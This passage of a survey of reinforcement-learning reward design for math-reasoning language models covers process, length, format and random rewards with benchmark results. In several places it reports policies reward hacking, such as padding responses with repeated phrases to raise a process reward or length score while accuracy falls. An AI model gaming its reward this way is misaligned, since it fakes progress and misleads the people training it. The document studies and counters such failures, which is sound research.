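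A separate proof, for an idealized update, shows that the guaranteed improvement grows when the prover distinguishes sharply between the steps the policy might write, and shrinks when the prover and the policy disagree about which steps help. A prover weaker than the policy can therefore still be useful.

In the experiments, a network trained to predict the prover's progress was used to train Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Accuracy rose by 11 points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger. Both gains were more than 7 points larger than those from the outcome reward alone, and the policies learned about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, although both soon surpassed it. Most values of α from 0.5 to 6 helped to some degree, so the result did not depend on one carefully chosen weight.

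Policies trained on progress also found a wider range of solutions. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the smaller policy trained on outcomes alone solved fewer problems than the model had before reinforcement learning, while the one trained on progress solved more. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to failed rollouts, where the outcome reward discourages every step but the progress reward still encourages the useful ones.

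These gains are much larger than the one or two points that earlier work found with PRMs, but the speed-up excludes the large amount of computation needed to train the predictor. For that training, they estimated the chance of success at more than 300,000 points in solutions, using 20 completions for each, or about six million in total. The smaller policy's whole training run, with 10,000 updates and a batch size of 32, needed about 320,000 responses. A predictor can be reused in several runs, which reduces the extra computation per run. They also limited responses to 512 tokens, far less than current reasoning models write.

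### The chance that no step has gone wrong

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, also base the reward on the chance of success, but estimate it from the chance of a fatal mistake at each step. They call this conditional reward modeling, or CRM. Let h_t be the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has. The chance that a solution with T steps contains no such mistake is

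$$S_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t)$$

and the reward for each step is

$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t)$$

The step rewards therefore add up to log S_T. If three steps have probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, then S_T is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.51. The rewards are −0.05, −0.11 and −0.51, for a total of −0.67. No reward is positive, so padding can't raise the total. Unlike PURE's minimum, this total counts every doubtful step, so a second doubtful step lowers it further.

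Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model on Math-Shepherd's solutions, which have labels for each step and for the final answer. The model learns to give a high S_T to solutions with the right answer and a low S_T to the others, and to locate the first fatal mistake. An ordinary PRM scores each step separately, so its scores need not add up to a good prediction of whether the answer is right.

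Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, with log S_t as the potential, and cite its guarantee that shaping doesn't change which policies are best. The guarantee doesn't apply to CRM, because it requires a finished response to have a potential of zero, and CRM leaves log S_T in the total. In the runs without a verifier, log S_T is the entire reward, so the method depends on how well the model predicts correctness.

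They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on six benchmarks. The table averages the three larger ones (MATH-500, OlympiadBench and Minerva) separately from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23, which have only 100 questions between them.

| Reward | Larger benchmarks | AIME and AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 46.8% | 26.9% |
| PURE, step scores only | 47.8% | 36.6% |
| CRM only | 52.4% | 44.7% |
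| Outcome only | 50.9% | 36.4% |
| PURE and outcome | 54.6% | 38.9% |
| CRM and outcome | 55.2% | 44.1% |

CRM used no known answers during reinforcement learning, yet it did at least as well as the outcome reward. It led by 1.5 points on the larger benchmarks and by 8.3 on the small ones, where chance matters more. Adding the outcome reward to CRM gained almost three points on the larger benchmarks, but on AIME 2024 the combination solved 10 of 30 questions, while CRM alone solved 13. PURE's best result also looks more doubtful, because PURE with known answers scored 70.0% on AMC23 in this comparison, while Cheng and colleagues reported 82.5%.

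With the ordinary PRM, reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the policy filled its responses with repeated phrases. Training with CRM stayed stable. This stability depended on both the reward model and the logarithm, since reward hacking still occurred when training used the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores or CRM's 1 − h_t without the logarithm.

The failure without the logarithm is harder to explain. Adding up positive rewards should encourage extra steps, but the policy's responses became much shorter.

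### DeepSeek's objections and the replies

*DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. Besides reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining, it explains that a step is hard to define in general reasoning, and that its correctness is hard to judge because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. DeepSeek-AI still found PRMs useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but in large-scale training the benefit was small compared with the extra computation. It did not claim that its failure ruled the approach out.

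Most of the later work addresses reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI considers it inevitable when a PRM provides the only reward, and Cheng and colleagues' results support that view. In Cheng and colleagues' main runs, however, using known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented reward hacking. CRM may be a counterexample to DeepSeek-AI's view, since it remained stable without known answers.

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, avoid retraining by keeping the PRM fixed and limiting its influence on wrong answers. They subtract the average PRM score of the wrong answers in a group from each wrong answer's score, then add the result, times a weight, to the ordinary advantage. In one example, the policy had to maximize a fraction with four positive variables. It assumed all four were equal and answered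 3/4, although the maximum is about 0.81. The solution looked orderly, and its PRM score was 0.736. The wrong answers in its group averaged 0.643, so its bonus shrank to 0.093.

The subtraction changes the direction of the update as well as reducing its noise, although they argue that it only reduces noise. A bonus shared by all wrong answers would make them more likely, and the subtraction removes it. Some wrong answers still get a positive bonus, and when a whole group is wrong, the PRM alone determines which ones are reinforced. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and eight rollouts per problem, this method reached 74.9% on MATH-500 and 59.0% on AMC23, averaged over ten random seeds. Training on outcomes alone with 16 rollouts reached 69.7% and 52.0%.

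The progress reward avoids the difficulty of judging steps, since a program can estimate the chance of success by sampling. But like Math-Shepherd's labels, this estimate doesn't show whether a step is valid. None of these studies trained a policy with more than 9 billion parameters, so the objection about compute remains open at large scale.

Researchers have paid the least attention to how a step is defined. Setlur and colleagues split solutions at line breaks, and Zhang and colleagues split them at blank lines. Both methods work for short, orderly solutions, but R1-Zero's responses were far longer and often went back to correct earlier mistakes. PURE would score such a response by its worst mistake even if the policy later fixed it. The PRM by Gan and colleagues addresses this problem more directly because it gives credit for correcting faulty reasoning.

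## Rewards for shorter or longer reasoning

Length rewards avoid the scoring errors of process reward models, but deciding how many tokens a problem needs is hard. *SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested R1-Distill-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions. It averaged 14,829 tokens per AIME 2025 problem and got 35.0% right. Cutting its reasoning off at about 4,000 tokens reduced accuracy to 10.8%.

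Responses can also grow longer without becoming more accurate. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained the same model with GRPO and the outcome reward alone. Its MATH-500 responses grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, but its accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On AIME 2024, its responses shortened from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens, while accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.1%.

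### How the loss formula lengthens wrong answers

Some of the growth comes from GRPO itself. In the original formula, each token of rollout i gets the weight

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where A_i is the rollout's advantage and |o_i| its number of tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that this division creates a bias. Take two wrong answers with an advantage of −1, one of 500 tokens and one of 5,000. Each token of the short answer gets −0.002 and each token of the long one −0.0002, so training discourages the short answer's tokens ten times as strongly. Among right answers, the same division favors the short ones. A policy that often fails therefore learns to write longer failures.

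Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by the same constant for every rollout, such as the maximum length, and drops the division by the group's standard deviation. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with each version, responses grew in both runs, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test sets much shorter, with similar accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not contain it. Some of the growth that researchers took for deeper reasoning in early replications of R1-Zero may therefore have been an artifact of this division.

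*RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers separate evidence that the bias comes from wrong answers. A policy trained on both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, still recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer without becoming more accurate. Dr. GRPO removes an accidental push toward length but doesn't reward brevity, so designers who want shorter responses have to add a reward for them.

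### The main designs

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, write most length rewards in one form:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + \gamma \, R_{\text{len}}$$

Here R_acc is the outcome reward, R_len depends on the response's length ℓ, and γ is the weight on the length reward, which can be set to zero, for example when the answer is wrong. Later work followed four designs from 2025.

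Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used a penalty relative to the group. With ℓ_min and ℓ_max as the shortest and longest lengths in the group, the length reward for a right answer is

$$R_{\text{len}} = 0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

A wrong answer gets the same amount if it is negative and zero otherwise, so a short wrong answer earns no bonus.

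DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, penalizes only responses that approach a token limit ℓ_T. The penalty starts at a distance ℓ_C before the limit and grows steadily to 1:

$$R_{\text{len}} = \frac{\ell_T - \ell_C - \ell}{\ell_C} \quad \text{for } \ell_T - \ell_C < \ell \le \ell_T$$

L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck, trains the policy to hit a target length. The prompt contains the target as an instruction to think for that number of tokens, as *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes, and the reward falls by a fixed amount α for every token above or below it:

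$$R_{\text{len}} = -\alpha \, |\ell - \ell_{\text{target}}|$$

Arora and Zanette penalize right answers only. They measure how far a response is from the group's average length, in standard deviations, and use the sigmoid function σ to turn this into a number between 0 and 1:

$$R_{\text{len}} = -\alpha \, \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \text{mean}(\ell)}{\text{std}(\ell)}\right)$$

Suppose a group has just two rollouts, a right answer of 8,000 tokens and a wrong one of 2,000.

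| Design | Settings in this example | Right, 8,000 tokens | Wrong, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | γ = 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| DAPO | Limit 10,000, penalty from 6,000 | 0.50 | 0 |
| L1 | Target 3,000, α = 0.0003 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Arora and Zanette | α = 0.2 | 0.85 | 0 |

The wrong answer scores higher only under L1, because the penalty for missing the target by 5,000 tokens is larger than the reward for a right answer. With this α, the penalty cancels that reward once the answer's length is 3,333 tokens from the target. Ranking a wrong answer above a right one may be acceptable when a user has asked for a particular length, but it conflicts with training for accuracy.

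### Paying wrong answers to be longer

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate long solutions, then used PPO with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Responses grew until many reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and training accuracy fell, at times to nearly zero.

They replaced this reward with one that depends on length along a cosine curve:

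$$R = r_L + \frac{r_0 - r_L}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi \ell}{\ell_{\max}}\right)$$

Here r₀ is the reward at zero length, r_L is the reward at the length limit, and ℓ_max is the limit. Right and wrong answers have separate values of r₀ and r_L. A right answer scores higher if it is short, while a wrong answer is penalized less if it is long, which encourages the policy to continue when it has probably not found the answer. A response that hits the limit gets a fixed penalty. For example, if the reward falls from 1 to 0.5 for right answers and rises from −1 to −0.5 for wrong ones, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the right answer of 8,000 tokens scores 0.75 and the wrong one of 2,000 scores −0.98.

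The cosine reward made length and accuracy much more stable and improved test results. With enough training, however, the policy learned to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. Yeo and colleagues counted the word "alternatively" as a sign of a new approach, and the policy used it less often. Length was therefore a flawed measure of reasoning, because repetition counted as extra reasoning.

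Penalizing repeated phrases made responses shorter and raised test accuracy. The penalty worked best when it applied to the repeated tokens instead of the whole response. It also had to be stronger when training accuracy was low, because the cosine reward favors length only in wrong answers, and a weak policy produces many wrong answers. When Yeo and colleagues also gave higher rewards to longer correct answers, response length grew explosively.

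### When length and accuracy collapse together

Rewards for brevity can fail in the other direction. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) describes runs in which the length penalty comes to dominate and accuracy drifts downward. To find the cause, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with a range of length rewards under identical conditions, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem for 1,200 steps. Apart from a separate format reward, their main comparison used

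$$R = c + 0.3\,c\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right) - \beta\,(1 - c)\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens. The second term is a bonus for short right answers. The third applies only to wrong answers, with weight β. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and average length in tokens. Before training, the model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

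| β | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6% (4,678) | 87.0% (2,977) | 84.4% (2,255) |
| 0, second run | 87.8% (2,778) | 67.8% (970) | 59.6% (591) |
| 0.01 | 87.8% (2,879) | 65.4% (1,005) | 65.8% (901) |
| 0.05 | 88.0% (3,366) | 62.8% (832) | 61.8% (991) |
| 0.10 | 86.8% (3,874) | 82.8% (1,812) | 66.2% (1,453) |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a length penalty on wrong answers makes collapse almost inevitable. When every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, so training favors the shortest ones on the problems that need the most reasoning. This plausibly explains the result of another of their runs, which penalized every response by 0.3ℓ/L. At the end of that run, the model scored 68.0% on MATH-500 and solved none of the AIME 2025 problems.

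The table is weaker evidence for this explanation. As printed, the formula penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, which should make wrong answers longer. One of the two runs with β = 0 also collapsed, as early as any of the others. A run with GRPO-LEAD, an existing design, collapsed too, although its formula gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length.

Lee and colleagues' second explanation, the pressure on right answers, fits all of these collapses. Consider a group in which every answer is right. Under the outcome reward alone, it produces no update. With the brevity bonus, the advantage becomes

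$$A_i = -\frac{\ell_i - \text{mean}(\ell)}{\text{std}(\ell)}$$

The weight of 0.3 cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose a group consists of two right answers, of 2,990 and 3,000 tokens. Their rewards differ by only 0.0004, but GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for a right and a wrong answer. With two rollouts, the advantages are always +1 and −1, however small the difference in reward. Lee and colleagues describe such advantages as growing without limit as the lengths converge, but the formula bounds them.

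Such groups are common on easy problems, so much of the training on those problems rewards only brevity, and a smaller weight doesn't help. The groups start to contain wrong answers only after the policy's responses have become too short to be reliable. This doesn't explain why one run with β = 0 stayed stable, and measuring how often each design collapses would take many more runs.

One way to remove this pressure is to discard groups in which every answer is right, as Li and colleagues do. Hu and colleagues instead recalculate the weight of the length reward for each group:

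$$\lambda = \frac{p_{\text{err}}}{\text{mean}(R_{\text{len}}) - \min(R_{\text{len}})}$$

where p_err is the share of wrong answers. This is the largest weight at which no right answer gets a negative advantage. Suppose a quarter of the answers are wrong, the average length reward is −500 and the lowest is −3,000. The weight is then 0.25/2,500 = 0.0001, so the longest right answer scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, exactly the group's average. If no answer is wrong, the weight is zero. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, replacing this weight with a fixed one lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks from 61.9% to 57.5%.

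Lee and colleagues propose ACOER, which gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers. It compares each correct answer's length with a budget, set at 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, and reduces the bonus when training accuracy drops. The policy reached 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before training. But they report only one ACOER run, and the simpler version with β = 0 also stayed stable in one of its two runs.

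In the same setup, the outcome reward alone kept accuracy at 88.8% and still shortened responses by 26%. Responses probably became shorter because training limited reasoning to 8,192 tokens, and a response that reached the limit before answering received no reward for correctness. Yeo and colleagues also describe the token limit acting as a hidden length penalty.

### Multiplying the reward

Li and colleagues multiply the outcome reward by a factor that depends on length:

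$$R = R_{\text{acc}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell / \text{mean}(\ell)}$$

They call the method Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³. With their α of 0.33, the right answer of 8,000 tokens in the earlier pair scores 1/(1 + 0.33 × 1.6) = 0.65, and the wrong one scores 0 whatever its length. When they instead subtracted a penalty from every response, the policy rapidly shortened its responses and lost accuracy at every weight they tried. Training collapsed when they used Kimi k1.5's reward.

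In mathematics, where R_acc is 0 or 1, multiplying is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from right answers only. Arora and Zanette's design already subtracted such a penalty, and so does the one in *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), used to train a 3-billion-parameter model. The two methods differ when rewards can take intermediate values, as in training on human preferences, which Li and colleagues also tested. So in mathematics, GR³'s advantage over earlier designs must come from its other parts, such as the shape of the penalty, the discarded groups and the choice of α.

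A short trial at the start of training sets α to the largest value at which a correct response of average length almost never scores below the group's average. With α = 1, responses became much shorter, but accuracy improved little over the starting model.

The table compares GR³ with ordinary GRPO, both starting from R1-Distill-7B.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4% (13,213) | 57.1% (11,079) | 60.1% (7,923) |
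| AIME 2025 | 39.4% (14,032) | 44.7% (12,540) | 46.9% (8,582) |
| AMC23 | 89.8% (6,385) | 90.3% (7,256) | 93.0% (3,090) |
| MATH-500 | 92.1% (3,994) | 92.1% (5,006) | 94.0% (1,764) |

GR³ was more accurate than GRPO on all four tests and used between 28% and 65% fewer tokens. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter responses concentrate the training signal on the steps that matter. They did not test this directly, and discarding groups in which every response was correct could also have contributed. The results show that a length reward can shorten responses without reducing accuracy, even on AIME problems.

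### Training only on short, correct answers

Zhao and colleagues ask whether such designs are necessary. They start from GRPO and remove its KL penalty, the division by the standard deviation and the subtraction of the group's average. They also replace the length formula with a cutoff, so that a response earns 1 if it is right and has at most 3,500 tokens, and 0 otherwise. Responses that earn 0 then have no effect on the update. This reduces the method to ordinary supervised training on the policy's own latest responses that are both right and short, which they call on-policy supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The filter still acts as a reward, but there is no weight to tune.

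R1-Distill-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 73.3% to 72.8% after training, while its average length fell from 8,199 to 2,454 tokens. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9% and length fell from 10,178 to 2,186 tokens.

ThinkPrune, an earlier method, uses the same kind of cutoff with GRPO. Its 7-billion-parameter policy scored 69.7% with 4,188 tokens. Zhao and colleagues think GRPO hurt the results by penalizing correct answers slightly over the cutoff as if they were wrong. On-policy SFT ignores those answers. It also took about 30% of the training time. But the two algorithms differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

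When the loss divided each response's contribution by its own length, as GRPO does, both length and accuracy fell almost to zero after about 250 steps. Liu and colleagues' analysis predicts the direction of this effect, because every response that passes the filter is correct and the division favors short correct answers. Dividing by the length of the longest response in the batch kept training stable. The policy also needed fresh samples. When Zhao and colleagues generated the data for 50 steps in advance, responses shortened less and accuracy dropped substantially.

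The on-policy SFT results support using a simple filter to shorten the reasoning of a model that already reasons well, but they don't show that the filter can replace a length reward when the aim is also to raise accuracy. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 54.0% to 52.6% with on-policy SFT and rose from 52.4% to 60.1% with GR³, though GR³ used about 70% more tokens than on-policy SFT.

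### Easy problems and hard problems

Averages over several benchmarks can hide where a method loses accuracy. The table gives Zhao and colleagues' results for R1-Distill-7B, with tests ordered from easiest to hardest and average tokens in parentheses. The last column averages AIME 2024 and 2025. LASER, another design from 2025, rewards correct answers shorter than a target length and wrong answers longer than it.

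| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.5% (1,701) | 93.0% (4,132) | 46.3% (14,219) |
| Arora and Zanette | 87.3% (371) | 90.9% (2,014) | 46.3% (10,377) |
| L1 | 91.7% (1,371) | 91.4% (1,708) | 35.0% (3,256) |
| ThinkPrune | 92.2% (862) | 91.3% (1,984) | 38.6% (7,348) |
| LASER | 92.1% (930) | 92.0% (1,857) | 45.7% (6,187) |
| On-policy SFT | 92.6% (498) | 91.4% (1,178) | 46.3% (4,317) |

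Arora and Zanette's penalty lowered scores by five points on the easiest problems but did not lower them on the hardest. L1 and ThinkPrune lowered scores on the hardest problems but not on the easiest. A fixed length target or limit restricts hard problems most because they need the longest responses. A penalty based on length relative to the group adapts to each problem, but it keeps favoring shorter responses on easy problems, where nearly every answer is right.

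Li and colleagues found the same split in a separate comparison. Ordinary GRPO reached 41.0% on AIME 2024 and 87.2% on MATH-500. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell to 32.5% on AIME but only to 86.5% on MATH-500. With Arora and Zanette's penalty at a weight of 0.2, AIME accuracy held at 41.3%, but MATH-500 accuracy dropped to 60.5%. Cutting the weight to 0.01 lengthened MATH-500 responses only slightly, from 1,265 to 1,349 tokens, and raised accuracy only to 76.0%. Such a small effect on length would be expected if groups with only right answers were causing the compression.

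Easy problems therefore allow large but limited cuts in reasoning. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model could still solve grade-school problems with 90% less reasoning. According to the paper, accuracy falls sharply once responses become too short for the model's ability.

Lee and colleagues' results for ACOER show the difference within a single benchmark. MATH-500 sorts its problems into five levels.

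| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2,814 | 603 |
| 2 | 95.6% | 96.7% | 3,266 | 845 |
| 3 | 91.4% | 92.4% | 4,374 | 1,580 |
| 4 | 89.8% | 90.6% | 6,062 | 2,071 |
| 5 | 78.4% | 74.6% | 8,404 | 3,986 |

The model solved one more problem at each of levels 2, 3 and 4, and five fewer at level 5. These differences could be due to chance, but the overall accuracy of 88.4% does not show that the only loss was on the hardest problems.

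Hu and colleagues evaluated three ThinkPrune models with 1.5 billion parameters. As the training limit tightened from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 84.0% to 83.3% on MATH-500, and from 22.5% to 20.0% to 16.7% on AIME 2025. They sampled four responses to each of the 30 AIME problems, so the decline there was only from 27 to 20 correct answers out of 120. On such problems, the choice between long and short reasoning resembles the earlier example in which long reasoning succeeded 60% of the time and short reasoning 40%.

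SmartThinker tries to avoid this trade-off by estimating the best length for each problem. It assumes that the lengths of all rollouts follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of the right answers another with μ₂ and σ₂. If the right answers vary less, the chance of success is highest at

$$\ell_{\text{opt}} = \mu_2 - \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2}\,(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

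For instance, if all rollouts average 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and the correct ones average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 1,500, the estimate is about 3,700 tokens. Only correct answers longer than this lose reward. If the correct answers tend to be the longer ones, the estimate rises and the penalty can disappear.

These estimates are rough because each problem has only eight rollouts, and a correlation between length and success doesn't prove that shortening a response would make it right. The method still worked well in the experiments. R1-Distill-7B's accuracy rose from 92.3% to 93.0% on MATH-500 with 30% fewer tokens, and from 35.0% to 40.8% on AIME 2025 with 37% fewer. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a stronger model, rose from 69.2% to 71.7% on AIME 2025 with 36% fewer tokens. The AIME gains amount to seven and three more right answers out of 120, respectively.

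Hu and colleagues also examined what the shorter responses left out. They had another language model classify the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning on 50 MATH-500 problems. Before training, 87% of the reasoning explored alternative approaches and 6% was steps central to the solution. Afterward, the shares were 77% and 16%. The share spent on checking and explaining stayed just under 3%, so most of the reduction in length on these problems came from exploring alternatives less, not from checking less often.

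## Rewards for format and language

A format reward usually checks that a response puts its reasoning and its answer in separate tags, or that it puts the final answer in a box. A program can check this layout exactly, and the verifier depends on it to find the answer. Neither check evaluates the mathematics, so a response containing only a boxed 7 passes the second check on every problem.

The outcome reward already encourages the right format, because an answer that the verifier can't find earns nothing. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used no separate format reward. It gave 1 point if the text between the answer tags matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. With a suitable prompt, the model often used the tags even before training, and it soon learned to use them reliably. A separate format reward is most useful when the model almost never produces the required format, since the outcome reward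 then has nothing to reinforce. However, a strict format reward can also harm such models the most.

### A penalty that ranks wrong answers above right ones

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Base models have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For comparison, they also tried a reward of −1 for any response without the required format. In a group with one rollout of each kind, GRPO would turn these rewards into the following advantages.

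| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, in a box | 1 | +1.51 |
| Right, no box | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, in a box | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong, no box | −1 | −0.90 |

This is a ranking conflict. The update makes the boxed wrong answer more likely and the unboxed right answer less likely. If a model rarely uses the box, training discourages the reasoning that produced most of its right answers.

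Llama-3.1-8B, which struggled with the format, collapsed when trained with the penalty, and its responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate. With the outcome reward alone, its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but with the penalty it also lost accuracy later in training, and its reasoning became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues conclude that rigid format rules limit exploration. That explains the Llama result better than the Qwen result, because a model that already uses the box should seldom incur the penalty.

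The size of the penalty probably matters. Singh and colleagues used a strict verifier that gave correct but unboxed answers a reward of 0, the same as wrong answers, and this did not lower accuracy. A penalty of −1 gives correct but unboxed answers a lower reward than wrong ones.

### Training on format and length alone

If a format reward teaches only layout, a policy trained on it alone should not get much better at mathematics. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training with GRPO on about 17,000 problems, without using the answers. The format reward was 1 if the response had a box containing a valid mathematical expression and 0 otherwise. Another version added a length reward that peaked at half the 3,072-token limit. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023. The last column divides the gain from format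 alone by the gain from the outcome reward.

| Starting model | Before | Outcome | Format | Format and length | Share of outcome gain from format alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after extra training | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% | 59% |
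| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 13.7% | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% | 44% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format reward matched the outcome reward for about 15 steps, which produced roughly 85% of the total improvement. After that, accuracy barely moved, even after 100 steps. GRPO's group comparison helps explain the plateau, because a group produces no update when all eight rollouts have the right format. Before training, 87.3% of this model's responses had the right format. If that rate were the same on every problem, about 34% of groups would produce no update. At the 96.3% reached with the format reward, about 74% would produce none, although many answers are still wrong.

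The same mechanism may explain why the policy didn't reduce its responses to a boxed guess. Once every response in a group contains a boxed answer, dropping the reasoning brings no extra reward.

The format and length reward beat the outcome reward by 3.8 points on the 7-billion-parameter model, but more than half of that lead comes from two extra AIME questions. Xin and colleagues also report that the format and length reward reaches over 90% of the outcome reward's performance on every model. That figure compares final scores, so it includes the accuracy each model had before training. Mathstral would reach 72% without learning anything. The format and length reward recovered 78% of the outcome reward's gain on the 72-billion-parameter model and 85% on Llama, which is still a lot for a method that doesn't use correct answers.

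### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and removed all information from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under five rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

| What earns a reward of 1 | Change on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The right answer | +29.1 points |
| The most common answer among 64 samples from the starting model | +27.1 |
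| A common answer that is known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any non-empty box | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The coin-toss reward overtook the format reward late in training. At step 150, accuracy was 71.4% with the format reward and 65.0% with the coin toss. By step 300, accuracy with the format reward had fallen to 63.2%, while accuracy with the coin toss had risen to 70.8%.

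The results were very different for other model families. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse when rewards were random or given for wrong answers, but OLMo2 improved clearly when training rewarded right answers.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to the Qwen2.5-Math models' tendency to write code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Every reward made code more common at first, and with random rewards the share of responses containing code eventually exceeded 95%. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the accuracy gain came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

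Starting each response with a sentence announcing a Python solution raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. The format reward for boxed answers stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it was restricted to responses without Python, while rewarding right answers still helped under the same restriction. The format reward had apparently worked by making the model use Python more often, which was already its habit.

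It is less clear why random rewards should favor any habit, since GRPO subtracts the group's average and so random rewards make each response more likely as often as less likely. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far one batch can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, the upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.9 is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so only decreases are limited, at 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.05 is limited in both directions, at 0.06 and 0.04. Over many random updates, tokens that were already likely gain probability.

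With clipping turned off, 650 steps of random rewards no longer reproduced the effect, and runs with different random seeds improved or worsened by chance. However, the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites later work that found the clipping bias too small to matter and reported gains in other model families. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model, but on only two types of task.

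The prompt may supply part of the missing information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of problems. The outcome depended strongly on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a math problem.

### Memory, templates and missing boxes

Some of the gain may come from memorization. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, can reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards push the model toward retrieving memorized answers. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, which was released after the models' training data ended.

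Memory can't explain all of the improvement, though. Xin and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three benchmarks they consider free of this problem, including AIME 2025. Average accuracy rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with the format reward and to 16.3% with the outcome reward.

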